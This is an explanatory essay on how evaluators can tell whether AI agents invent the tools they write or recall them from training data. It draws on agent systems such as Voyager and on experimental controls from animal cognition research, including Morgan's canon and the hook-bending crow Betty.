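# Testing whether AI agents invent and reuse tools: experimental controls from animal cognition research

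## Tool-making by AI agents and the question evaluators face

An AI agent is a language model inside a software loop that lets it run commands, read and write files, see the results and try again. Many agents now write small programs for their own later use. Evaluators want to know what ability produces these programs, and in particular whether an agent works a program out or remembers it. Comparative psychologists, who study animal minds, have faced a similar question about crows, apes and parrots for about a century, and have developed experimental controls to answer it.

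Suppose a user gives an agent a folder of files from an old temperature logger and asks for a chart. The files are binary with an unfamiliar extension, and no program on the machine can open them. The agent prints the first few hundred bytes, notices that a pattern repeats every twelve bytes, and writes a short script that reads each block as a time followed by a temperature. The first readings are several million degrees. The agent reverses the byte order, gets a plausible 19 °C, saves the script with a one-line description, and draws the chart. A month later the user sends another folder of logger files, and the agent finds the script and runs it.

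The chart is correct, but it doesn't show how the agent came up with the decoder. The agent may have worked out the layout from the bytes. But its training data include a great deal of public code, so it may have reproduced a decoder somebody else wrote for this format or a very similar one. It is also unclear whether saving the script helped. An agent that can write the decoder in half a minute could write it again, so the second folder might have gone just as smoothly without the saved copy.

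For an agent, a *tool* is a function, script, stored skill or assembled object that it makes or picks up and then uses to reach a goal. *Tool use* means using an object that is already there, as when an agent calls a calculator or a crow probes a crack with a stick from the ground. *Tool-making* means producing or altering a tool. *Tool innovation* is the narrower case of making a kind of tool that nobody has shown the maker and that it does not routinely make. Whether a case counts as innovation therefore depends on the maker's *prior repertoire*, which is everything it could already do before the test. An animal's repertoire is its natural and learned routines, while a model's is whatever it absorbed in training, which nobody has fully listed. The logger script is clearly a case of tool-making, but it is hard to determine whether it is also innovation.

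### How an agent makes and keeps a tool

Most tool-making agents follow a cycle set by three systems from 2023. The agent receives a task, writes code for a tool (on its own initiative or because it was instructed to), tests the code by running it, and stores it with a description in a *library*. When a later task arrives, the agent searches the library and reuses what fits. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies tasks, tools, memory and feedback, and scores the result.

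In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into better equipment. GPT-4 proposed each task based on the agent's inventory, surroundings, and past successes and failures, then wrote a program to carry it out. The researchers prompted it to write generic functions that later ones could reuse. The harness ran the program in the game and returned feedback, such as a message that a chestplate needed seven more iron ingots, or a code interpreter error. A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it was not, the model revised the program, and after four failed rounds, the agent moved on to another task.

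When a program passed, the system stored it in the library, indexed by an embedding of its description. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. For each new task, the system drafted a rough plan, combined it with feedback from the game, and retrieved the five stored programs whose descriptions were closest to the result. GPT-4 received these programs as input when it wrote the next one and could build on them.

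Voyager collected 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with. They also gave it four new tasks in a fresh world, starting with an empty inventory, with three attempts per task. It succeeded in all twelve attempts. A version without the library succeeded in eleven but was slower, averaging between 26 and 36 rounds per task, compared with 18 to 21 for the full agent. The sample is small, but on these tasks the library seems mainly to have saved time.

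*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (LATM; Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides the work between models to save money. An expensive model, GPT-4, wrote a Python function from three solved examples of a type of problem. It then turned three more examples into unit tests, which call the function and compare the result with the known answer. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, used the function and these sample calls to solve 240 test problems. For a stream of mixed requests, Cai and colleagues added a third model, the dispatcher, which looks for a stored tool that fits each request. If it finds none, it sends the request elsewhere and keeps it as an example until there are enough similar ones to justify making a tool.

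For the six types of problem, GPT-4 wrote a search through all possible orderings, a simulation, a stack, a sort, a routine for the Chinese remainder theorem and an intersection of time intervals. These are all textbook material, but the model had to work out which method suited which problem, for instance that a puzzle about the order of five objects can be solved by checking every ordering against the stated conditions.

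*CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) separates making a general tool from using it on a particular problem. In the creation stage, ChatGPT writes a documented function for a kind of problem, such as a solver for three equations in three unknowns, without using the specific numbers. In the decision stage, it writes the code that calls the function with those numbers. An interpreter runs both, and the model uses any error message to correct the code. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this method reached 59.7% accuracy, a few points above both a variant that wrote the tool and the call together (57.2%) and a baseline in which the model wrote and repaired an ordinary one-off program (53.9%).

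CREATOR's prompt tells the model to create a tool and shows it examples, so its scores don't measure whether the model would have recognized the need for one. Qian and colleagues also assembled the Creation Challenge, about 2,000 questions that no existing tool or code package solves directly. Requiring that a solution also be new relative to ChatGPT's training data would be a stronger condition, since that data can include methods from textbooks or forum answers that nobody ever made into a package.

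### What agents do in late 2026

Self-made tools have since appeared in ordinary products, usually as *skills*. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder containing a file of instructions and, often, scripts. At start-up the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill. It opens the instructions when a description seems to match the task, and it can run a script without reading it. The model chooses a skill by reading these short descriptions, whereas Voyager found skills by measuring distances between embeddings.

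People write many of these skills, and agents write others with varying amounts of prompting. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) reports that staff kept seeing its model Claude write the same script to apply the company's style to slides, so they asked Claude to save it as a tool for itself. Claude wrote the script, but people noticed that it was worth keeping. OpenAI's coding agent Codex comes with a skill for creating skills, according to the company's *Agent Skills* documentation. Since June 2026, the Codex app has also been able to watch a user carry out a task on a Mac and write a skill from the demonstration (Vaughan, *Record and Replay*, 2026). By the definitions above, this is tool-making without innovation, because the user has shown the agent what to do.

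Research systems go further and draw skills from the agent's own past work. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes one called CODESKILL, which learns a policy for extracting procedures from records of earlier coding sessions, and another that adds a skill to its library only after execution confirms a reproducible speedup. The skill format has spread widely. *Skill Issue* (2026), a paper on optimizing skills for coding agents, notes that in August 2026 the standard's showcase listed at least 45 tools that had adopted it.

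Whether a stored tool is worth keeping has become a practical concern. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* reports that most people who write skills are experts in their own subject but have no way to tell whether a skill still works with a new model or has improved after an edit. The company responded by adding tests and benchmarks.

Benchmarks have made more progress in measuring the quality of tools than in establishing their origin. In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticize most evaluations for looking only at final answers, which don't show whether a failure came from a bad tool or from misuse of a good one. Their benchmark gives a model a plain statement of what is needed, tests the tools it produces, and then gives those tools to a fixed second model. It compares the second model's success with these tools to its success with reference tools. In a single pass, GPT-5.1,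 a 2025 model, produced software that launched about 76% of the time, but only 28% of its tools passed the unit tests under relaxed criteria and 16% under strict ones. An agent that runs and revises its code has a much better chance of passing.

Xia and colleagues also compare six tool-making benchmarks, including LATM and CREATOR, on seven features, such as whether the tests stay hidden while the model builds the tool. None of the seven features covers whether the model had encountered the tool before. The reference tools in Tool-Genesis come from public collections that the team searched in August and September 2025, so training data collected later may include their source code.

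### Retrieval and construction

*Retrieval* means producing a tool by recalling it, or a close variant, from training data. *Construction* means producing it by working out what the present problem requires, even if the parts are familiar. These are the ends of a scale. At the retrieval end, the logger's format has a published decoder and the agent types it out from memory. Further along, the agent remembers decoders for several similar loggers and adjusts the field sizes until the output looks right. Closer to construction, it infers the record length from repetition in the data and tests its guesses about each field. Even then, it uses a programming language it did not invent and the old idea that binary files consist of fixed-length records. Human programmers also rely on existing languages and ideas, so the standard for construction should not require every part to be new.

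The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls the middle of the scale *approximate retrieval*. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he argues that a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, combining remembered examples, whereas a database returns exactly what was stored. The model's output can therefore be new as a text and still depend entirely on those examples. He compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it may have had to think, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

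In Voyager, GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", an item that Minecraft did not have, although it had acacia planks and wooden axes. The name seems to be a sensible combination of things the model had presumably read about. Such combinations are often correct, so searching the training data for an exact copy of a tool cannot establish where the tool came from.

It is more useful to ask what each explanation predicts when the problem changes, which gives a working definition. An agent is retrieving to the extent that its success depends on how closely the problem resembles remembered ones, and constructing to the extent that its success depends on what the problem requires. Suppose the logger files from the earlier example use a published format. An evaluator keeps the identifying label at the start of each file but puts the temperature before the time in every record. An agent that relies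 on memory should write the familiar decoder and get nonsense, at least on its first attempt, while an agent that reads the layout from the bytes should write a decoder with the fields in the new order. In a second test, the evaluator replaces the label with an arbitrary one and keeps the published layout. The agent that relies on memory has now lost its cue and should do worse, while the other should write the same decoder as it would with the original label. Most real agents will probably fall somewhere in between, so the evaluator should measure how far the problem can move from familiar examples before the agent's tools stop working.

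Kambhampati's group ran a test of this sort on planning. GPT-4 solved about 30% of problems in Blocks World, a standard exercise in stacking blocks. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects but kept the logic the same, its performance collapsed. Ordinary planning software handles the disguised problems without difficulty. Kambhampati concluded that language models do not plan at all. He based this conclusion on GPT-4 and earlier models, so new tests are needed before applying it to the agents of 2026. The term and the method are useful even if he was wrong about the models.

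### Borrowing from research on animals

Comparative cognition is the study of how different species learn, remember and solve problems. The animals it studies cannot explain how they reached an answer, and they often reach a correct one in a way no human would. Several researchers have recently proposed that people who test AI systems adopt its methods.

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that researchers can miss an ability that is present or credit one that is absent. Early studies concluded that dogs cannot keep track of a hidden object, because dogs did badly when an experimenter moved a treat inside a container, left it behind a screen and showed them the empty container. Later work found that the container distracted them, and other measures suggest that dogs do have the ability. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to language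 models, which have made arithmetic mistakes with large numbers partly because they receive text in chunks that cut across the digits. A tool-making agent could also fail for reasons other than a lack of ability, for example if its harness shortened long outputs and so hid the repeating pattern in the logger file. Observers made the opposite error with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's faces.

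Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, condense practice in animal cognition research into five principles. Researchers should design control conditions as an opponent of their hypothesis would, vary the materials, study the kinds of failure as well as the rate, separate claims about behaviour from claims about its mechanism, and fit the test to the subject. The paper discusses Morgan's canon, the rule against crediting behaviour to a higher mental process if a lower one can explain it, under the third principle.

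In a 1967 study, chimpanzees learned to pick the picture that matched a sample and were right more than 90% of the time. Further controls revealed that they had learned 17 separate associations, one for each situation, rather than a general rule of matching. In later work, pigeons memorised individual answers when the experimenters used 24 pictures, but switched to a general rule when the set grew to as many as 768. The same species could do either on the same task, depending on how much there was to remember. This should make evaluators wary of treating whether a model "retrieves" or "constructs" as a fixed trait.

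Rane and colleagues then tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on transitive inference, which means concluding from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" that "A is bigger than C". The model scored 97% with animal names in their true order of size and 92% with random strings of characters. It scored 78% with the animals in reverse order, where the premises contradicted what it had learned about animals. In a final version, the researchers dropped the words for "bigger" and taught the order through trials marked correct or incorrect, as they would with a pigeon. GPT-4o quickly learned the training pairs but scored 40% on new ones, roughly chance. The result with reversed animals is easier to interpret because only the content changed. The final version changed both the wording and the format of the task, so it is hard to say which caused the low score.

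Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction and analogy in AI, made the case to a much larger audience in a 2025 NeurIPS keynote. In her written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she objects that almost all AI studies report only accuracy on a benchmark. Her six principles overlap with the five above and add a warning about researchers' tendency to see human traits in machines. Her group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models a set of visual puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the models got the answer right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Their other rules were either wrong or fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea. A decoder can likewise produce the right output by relying on an accidental feature of the files in one folder.

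Mitchell also describes how long such checking can take. A 2007 study reported that infants prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012 a second group pointed out that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top only in the helping scenes, and found that infants' choices followed the bouncing. The 2007 study's first author replied with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. AI research rarely goes through so many rounds of checking, and the model being tested would be off the market before they were finished.

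Rane and colleagues report the objection that language models are too unlike any animal for methods developed on animals to be worth applying, because the models use so much data and computing power and depend so heavily on language. They reply that animal cognition research has always dealt with extremely varied forms of intelligence, and that its designs have proved useful across that range. They concede that the results with language models may be less interesting than they hope.

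The reply seems right about the methods. A control condition does not assume that the subject resembles a chimpanzee, or that a chimpanzee resembles a person; the matching study was informative because the chimpanzees had solved the task in an unexpected way. The difference between models and animals matters more for the prior repertoire. An experimenter can raise a crow by hand and record every stick it has handled, whereas no evaluator can go through everything a large model was trained on. But unlike an experimenter working with a crow, the evaluator can start the same model from the same state a hundred times and change one byte of the file each time.

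## Morgan's canon and the choice between rival explanations

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that "in no case" may we credit an animal's action to "a higher psychical faculty" if one "which stands lower in the psychological scale" can account for it. Psychologists call this rule Morgan's canon, and many still use it to choose between rival explanations of an animal's behaviour. For the logger script, the canon seems to favour retrieval, since remembering a decoder looks simpler than working one out. But philosophers have criticised the canon's assumptions for decades, and some of those assumptions are even weaker when the subject is a language model.

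Morgan's scale ran from instinct at the bottom, through what he called intelligence (roughly, the ability to learn by association), to reason at the top. Steward (2018), in *Morgan's Canon*, points out that all three are mental, so the rule gives no preference to explanations in terms of nerves or chemistry. Morgan was also concerned with types of behaviour, such as web-spinning in spiders. If an animal had both a lower and a higher ability, he thought it mattered little which of them produced a particular act. Similarly, how an agent came by one decoder matters less to evaluators than how it will handle the next hundred unfamiliar files.

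Readers often misunderstood the rule, and in 1903 Morgan added a clause to it, which Abramson (2023) quotes in *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists*. The canon "by no means excludes" a higher explanation if researchers already have "independent evidence of the occurrence of these higher processes" in the same animal. Researchers may therefore credit a dog with reasoning when it opens a gate if it has already passed careful tests of reasoning. The clause permits this explanation but doesn't establish it, since the dog may still have opened the gate out of habit.

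### Clever animals and killjoys

Morgan objected to the use of anecdotes as evidence. Darwin wrote of seeing dogs lick cats "with whom they were friends", which Bruni, Perconti and Plebe (2018) cite in *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits* as typical of his style. George Romanes, who wrote *Animal Intelligence* (1882), worked in a similar way. *Consciousness reduced*, a history of early evolutionary psychology, describes a sharp exchange about instinct between him and Morgan in *Nature* in 1884. An anecdote usually records one success and leaves out the failures and whatever the animal had learned beforehand. A user's story about an agent that wrote its own decoder has the same gaps.

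Modest explanations of impressive behaviour are now called *killjoy explanations*, after the title of a 2010 paper by the psychologist Sara Shettleworth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, she argued that crows that seem to solve problems by insight (the best known is Betty, who bent a wire into a hook) may be drawing on their natural repertoire or responding to cues around them. Chimpanzees that seem to understand other minds may be following a set of innate and learned rules about social situations. Shettleworth applied the same reasoning to people, since research keeps finding simple and unconscious processes behind human behaviour.

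The preference for modest explanations has become routine. Buckner's *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'* describes a standard method in which researchers may offer a cognitive explanation only after ruling out an associative one.

### The case against the canon

To apply the canon, a researcher has to know which process is lower, but there is no agreed scale. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, lists several scales that psychologists have used: simple against complex abilities, reflexes against voluntary acts, and implicit against explicit memory. Shettleworth counts a process as lower if many species have it, assuming that widely shared processes are older.

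Which of two explanations is simpler can depend on how simplicity is measured. One hypothesis is that chimpanzees understand what others want and believe. Another is that they use only rules that link what others are doing now to what they will do next. Using such rules is a simpler kind of process, but Michael Tomasello and Josep Call objected that each new experimental result needs another rule, while a single ability to understand others covers them all. The mind-reading hypothesis is simpler if one counts assumptions.

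Even if researchers agreed on a scale, they would still have to show that lower processes are more likely to be at work. Morgan believed that a species could have a lower faculty without a higher one but never the reverse, which would make the lower faculty more likely. In *Simple Minds*, Heyes (2012) recounts how the philosopher Elliott Sober found a mistake in this argument. Morgan's own account of evolution let each faculty grow or shrink separately in each species, so a species could also have a higher faculty without a lower one.

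Later defenders of the canon offered other evolutionary arguments. For example, large brains use a lot of energy, and associative learning works so well that additional abilities may have brought little advantage. Simon Fitzpatrick, another philosopher, replied that such considerations favour the modest explanation for some species but the impressive one for others, such as a large-brained animal that lives in a complicated society and whose close relatives have the ability in question. These considerations therefore cannot justify a rule meant for every species.

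One argument for favouring associative explanations is that we know animals learn by association and only suspect that they reason. Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, call this circular, because in many of the experiments behind that knowledge, researchers credited association whenever they could not rule it out. The criticism seems only partly fair, because Heyes cites controlled demonstrations of associative learning in animals from honeybees to flatworms. In the best designs, a control group gets the same number of light flashes and food pellets as the other animals, but with no relation between the flashes and the food. Such results are positive evidence that a species can learn by association. The reasoning becomes circular when a researcher goes on to assume that association also produced some other behaviour that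 nobody has tested this way.

Critics also object that the canon leads researchers to miss real abilities. A sceptic can nearly always devise a lower explanation after seeing the results, so researchers cannot meet a burden of proof that requires them to exclude every one. Mikhalevich and colleagues cite Marta Halina's complaint that experiments on chimpanzee mind-reading test the mind-reading hypothesis, while the rival explanations are often devised afterwards and never tested.

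Buckner calls a related bias *anthropofabulation*, the habit of judging animals against an exaggerated picture of human intelligence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* extends the point to neural networks, arguing that critics examine the machine's performance closely but rarely ask how well people would score under the same rules. A human programmer given an unknown logger file, for example, would probably start by searching for a decoder someone else had written.

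Fitzpatrick proposes to replace the canon with what he calls *evidentialism*, the principle that researchers should not endorse one explanation over another, whether higher or lower, unless the evidence favors it. When the evidence supports both explanations equally, researchers following the canon choose the lower one, whereas those following evidentialism choose neither and run more experiments.

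### Why researchers keep it

Some philosophers think the critics have misread Morgan. Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich argued in 2017 that he rejected simplicity as a guide and wanted explanations that fit everything else we know, including how rare the higher faculties are likely to be. Adrian Currie reads the canon as a claim that ancient and easily evolved traits will appear in more species. Both readings make the canon a claim about how common various abilities are. This makes it much easier to defend, but it also means that the explanation to prefer can differ from one species to the next.

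Mercado agrees with the critics that the canon is unsound, but he doubts that their proposed replacement would settle many disputes. He was replying to the philosopher Tobias Starzak, who had argued that no scale of higher and lower processes gives a reason to prefer explanations from one end of it, and that researchers should prefer whichever explanation has more evidence behind it. Mercado objects that experimental results usually fit several interpretations about equally well, so relying on evidence would replace the canon's unjustified verdicts with "deadlocked juries". He adds that unsound principles have sometimes helped science, as when the loose anecdotes of Darwin and Romanes provoked the experiments that replaced them. He finds it hard to tell whether the canon has helped or held back the study of animal minds, and he warns that following it strictly could bias researchers towards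 underestimating animals' mental abilities. Deadlock is a real problem with many existing experiments, but the remedy is to design experiments for which the rival explanations predict different results, since a rule for breaking ties adds no information about the animal.

Many animal cognition researchers still consider the canon important. For *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton (2021) invited 1,001 researchers to take a survey, and 210 completed it. When asked whether the canon is important for interpreting results, 38.6% somewhat agreed and 31.9% strongly agreed. In the comments, 16 people criticized or qualified it. One wrote that it often leads to "more bias rather than less" and that evolutionary relationships are frequently a better guide. Another thought that using it well would require a clear and unbiased idea of which processes are lower.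 The survey omitted Morgan's clause about independent evidence, so some respondents may have been objecting to a stricter rule than the one he settled on. A researcher can also call the canon important while using it only as a reminder to consider explanations based on lower processes.

### Is retrieval lower than construction?

With language models, it is hard to say whether retrieval or construction is the simpler explanation. To retrieve a decoder, a model must have kept a usable trace of it from an enormous body of text. It must then identify the decoder as relevant from a file extension or a few hundred bytes, reproduce it accurately, and fit it to the user's folder. Construction can be simpler. A loop of a few lines will find a pattern that repeats every twelve bytes, and one of the tools that GPT-4 wrote in the LATM experiments tried every possible ordering of five objects. Mikhalevich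 and colleagues similarly note that association in animals looks simple but may take a good deal of computing power.

Counting assumptions doesn't settle the choice between explanations either. An evaluator who explains every tool by retrieval has to assume, for each one, that something close to it was in the training data, much as the chimpanzee rules multiply with each new result. But for a tool that handles a popular file format, that assumption is almost certainly true and shouldn't count against the explanation.

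Currie's reading of the canon applies best to AI agents, because it concerns how common something is. Retrieval is likely when there is plenty of public code for a problem, and unlikely when the problem involves a format that a small company invented last month and never published. An evaluator can estimate that likelihood for each problem, so they don't need a general rule that retrieval comes first.

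### Independent evidence from mathematics

Events in mathematics have made Morgan's 1903 clause relevant to AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, sometimes working with people, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A model cannot recall a finished proof from its training data if nobody had found one. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls earlier results of this kind an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

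In October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that most of the results are general proofs and only 21% are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by searching through cases.

The parts of such proofs can be familiar. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found the trick, and two papers that had used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". This is construction in the sense used here because, although the model had presumably learned the trick from the literature, nobody had shown it that the trick would work on those problems.

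These proofs are good evidence that the strongest models can produce things that were not in their training data, so an evaluator can no longer dismiss construction as beyond a machine's ability. They are much weaker evidence about how any particular tool was produced. Morgan's clause requires evidence from "the animal under observation", and the agent that wrote the logger script may run on a smaller model with far less time to think. OpenAI's results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, and the model still solved only about one problem in eleven, even counting partial solutions. A model that can construct a decoder also has no need to if it remembers one, just as a mathematician who proves new theorems still recites the quadratic formula from memory. Only ten of the 372 proofs come with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so outsiders cannot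 tell how the model produced most of them.

### Naming the rivals

Heyes recommends considering associative learning as a possible explanation but never assuming it by default, and specifying each explanation precisely enough that it makes different predictions from the others. Her example is an experiment by Horner and colleagues on six female chimpanzees. Each chose a coloured token from a bucket. One colour earned her a piece of banana, and the other earned a piece for her and one for a partner next door. The chimpanzees preferred the colour that fed both, and chose at random when there was no partner. Horner and colleagues took this as evidence that chimpanzees are sensitive to the needs of others.

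Heyes noticed that the banana came wrapped in noisy paper. The chimpanzees heard rustling just before every treat, so they may have come to like the sound, as Pavlov's dogs came to respond to a bell. Feeding the partner produced a second rustle. The trials without a partner cannot separate a liking for the sound from concern for the partner, because the second rustle was missing there as well. With silent wrapping, a chimpanzee that cares about her partner should still choose the generous token, while one that likes the noise should stop preferring it.

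At least five explanations deserve this treatment when an agent produces a working tool. The table sets them out for the logger script.

| Explanation | How the script came about | A revealing change to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The agent recalled a decoder for this format or a close relative | Keep the format's label but reorder the fields. The agent writes the familiar decoder, which fails. |
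| Trial and error | The agent tried one layout after another until the output looked right | Allow only one run. Success falls to the level of a lucky guess. |
| Cueing | Something in the test gave the layout away, such as a revealing file name | Remove the cue and leave the bytes alone. Success falls. |
| Fixed habit of building | The agent writes and saves a script for almost any file | Supply a decoder that already works. The agent writes another one anyway. |
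| Construction | The agent inferred the layout from the bytes | Reorder the fields. The new decoder follows the new order. |

Clever Hans's admirers overlooked cueing as an explanation. Unlike the other four explanations, a fixed habit explains why the agent made a tool at all, but not why the tool works. An agent could therefore make a tool out of habit and fill in its contents by retrieval.

Other mixtures are just as possible. The agent in the logger story reversed the byte order after it saw temperatures of several million degrees. That was trial and error, but the agent needed some knowledge of temperatures to recognize the error, and byte order was a sensible thing to suspect. An evaluator should expect several of the explanations to be partly true and ask how much of the agent's success each one accounts for.

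### Weighing a result with numbers

Once each explanation makes a prediction, an evaluator can measure how strongly a result favours one over another. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an evaluator thinks construction and retrieval are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. The agent then takes a transfer test, in which it must decode files with the same label as before but a new order of fields. An agent that constructs its tools would pass with probability 0.8, since even a capable agent sometimes makes mistakes. An agent that relies on retrieval would pass with probability 0.2, because it might remember another format that happens to fit. If the agent passes, the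 likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of construction, a probability of 80%. If it fails, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4, and the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of retrieval.

The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. For a very common format, the evaluator might start at 9 to 1 in favour of retrieval. The same pass then changes the odds to 9 to 4, so the probability of construction is still only about 31%. The mathematical proofs are a reason not to start with the odds of construction near zero, at least for the strongest models.

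Comparing only two explanations can also mislead if a third is available. Suppose the agent is allowed to run its code any number of times, so that trial and error would also pass the test with probability 0.8. If the three explanations start out equally likely, a pass leaves construction and trial and error at 44% each and retrieval at 11%. Construction is still four times as likely as retrieval, but its probability is now below 50%. The likelihood ratio between construction and trial and error is 1, which corresponds to Mercado's deadlocked jury. Repeating the test will not help distinguish these two explanations, but limiting the agent to a single run might.

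The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the lower explanation is not a "null hypothesis" that should stand until the data reject it, though some researchers call it one. A statistical null hypothesis gets its special status from the design of the experiment and the mathematics of the test, and neither gives that status to "the animal learned by association". In the calculation above, the starting odds favor retrieval only as far as the evaluator can justify.

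The probabilities in the formula are hard to justify. A laboratory could estimate them by training small models with and without the published format in their data and giving both the same test. Without such trials, the numbers mainly make an evaluator's assumptions explicit, so that a colleague who thinks a model relying on retrieval would pass half the time can see how much that changes the answer.

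### The costs of being wrong

The amount of evidence needed depends on the consequences of a mistake. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that researchers whose findings will shape animal policy should adjust their standards to the moral consequences of error. He proposed protecting a whole order of animals once there is one credible indicator of sentience in one of its species. Some critics found this too weak and others too strong, so agreeing that consequences matter does not settle how much evidence to require.

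A safety evaluator has reasons to set the threshold low. An evaluator who defaults to the modest reading may report that a model only recombines known attack scripts, and a developer may then release it with too few safeguards. A 20% probability of construction can be enough to justify precautions against a model that might invent new attacks. A company deciding whether to let an agent decode medical records in unfamiliar formats, without anyone checking, faces the opposite risk and might reasonably find 80% too low. The evaluator and the company can accept the same estimate of what the agent does and still act differently on it.

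For some decisions, it hardly matters whether a model invented a tool or retrieved it. An evaluator who finds that a model can produce a harmful program should report the danger in either case, because a retrieved program works as well as an invented one. The distinction matters chiefly for predicting how the model will handle problems unlike those it has seen, but it also affects the choice of remedy. If a developer removes the relevant documents from the training data, a model that relied on retrieval should lose the ability, while one that can construct the tool from general knowledge may keep it.

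## Checking whether the tool was already known

Before a test, an evaluator has to estimate how likely the agent is to retrieve a known tool rather than construct a new one, and that estimate depends on what the agent could already do. Researchers who study animal minds have to make the same kind of estimate, but in the most famous case of an animal making a tool, they had too little information to make it well.

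### Betty and the wire

New Caledonian crows use sticks to pull prey out of holes. *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) describes an experiment with two captive crows, a male and a female named Betty. The birds had to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical pipe and could choose between a straight wire and a hooked one. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away, and Betty bent the straight one into a hook and lifted out the bucket.

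The researchers then gave the pair only straight wire. Seven trials failed because a bird dropped the wire into the pipe. In the other ten, Betty bent the wire and got the food nine times, and the male got it once with a straight wire. Betty bent the wire by wedging one end in sticky tape near the apparatus, or holding it in her feet, and pulling the other end sideways with her beak. She nearly always tried the straight wire first, for about 15 seconds on average.

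The case that Betty had invented hook-making rested on her history. She had used ready-made wire hooks but had never seen anyone bend one, and her only experience of bendable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. Wild crows of her species did make hooks, but by other methods, and Weir and colleagues thought Betty's methods would be unlikely to work on natural materials. They concluded that at least one of their birds could modify a tool in a new way for a specific task. The result soon became a textbook example of animal intelligence.

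But Betty had hatched in the wild, and nobody knew what she had done before her capture as a juvenile in 2000. In 2002, researchers had only four brief sightings of how wild crows made hooked sticks. In 2004, researchers described ten more cases from two birds, which carved the hooks with their bills and didn't bend the sticks.

Klump, Sugasawa and colleagues (2015), in *Hook tool manufacture in New Caledonian crows*, studied a much larger group of 18 wild crows, which they caught and kept briefly in aviaries. They gave the birds forked stems from a shrub that the local crows prefer, along with food in holes drilled into logs. The birds made 85 tools, and ten of the 18 birds bent the shafts of some or all of theirs. All ten trapped the stick underfoot and bent it with the bill. One also pressed its tools against a hard surface. Another wedged one end of a stick in a hole and pulled the shaft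 sideways, as Betty had done with her wire.

Chance could explain why earlier observers did not see crows bend tools. Eight of the 18 crows never bent one, so if that proportion is typical, someone who watches only two birds has nearly a one in five chance of picking two that don't.

The bending seems to serve a purpose. St Clair and Rutz (2013), in *New Caledonian crows attend to multiple functional properties of complex tools*, gave eight wild-caught crows a stick without a hook, curved at one end and stripped of bark at the other. All eight probed for food with the curved end. Because plant stems are springy, a crow has to bend one well past the shape it wants, and the same vigorous pull leaves a pronounced bend in soft garden wire.

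Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* that Betty "may well have" used actions already in her natural repertoire, so her performance can "potentially be explained" without exceptional mental abilities. They say their observations do not rule out that she understood some of what the task required, or that she could invent new solutions. The field data also can't establish that Betty herself had ever bent a stick.

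A later experiment complicates the killjoy explanation. In *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools*, Weir and Kacelnik (2006) gave Betty aluminium strips, a new material that she had to bend for some tasks and unbend for others. She developed new bending techniques and modified the strip appropriately in four of the five trials that required unbending. However, St Clair and Rutz note that in five of the first ten trials of this study she tried to lift the bucket with the unmodified end. Rutz and colleagues think the 2002 experiment would have allowed a firmer conclusion if it had included a simple control task in which Betty did not need to bend the wire.

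### Species without the routine

A routine specific to New Caledonian crows can't explain success in a species that lacks it. Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery had already given the wire problem to four rooks in 2009. Rooks belong to the crow family, but nobody has seen them use foraging tools in the wild. Three of the four made a working hook on their first trial, and the other did so on its fourth. In a University of Cambridge announcement, Emery called this "the first unambiguous evidence of animal insight", partly because the people who had raised the birds by hand knew they had never made a hook from wire.

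However, the rooks had already used ready-made hooks on the same apparatus, so they may have known what shape to aim for. They also build nests from twigs, which may involve similar twisting and bending. Rutz and colleagues consider the rooks a more compelling case than Betty but want to know more about how rooks build nests.

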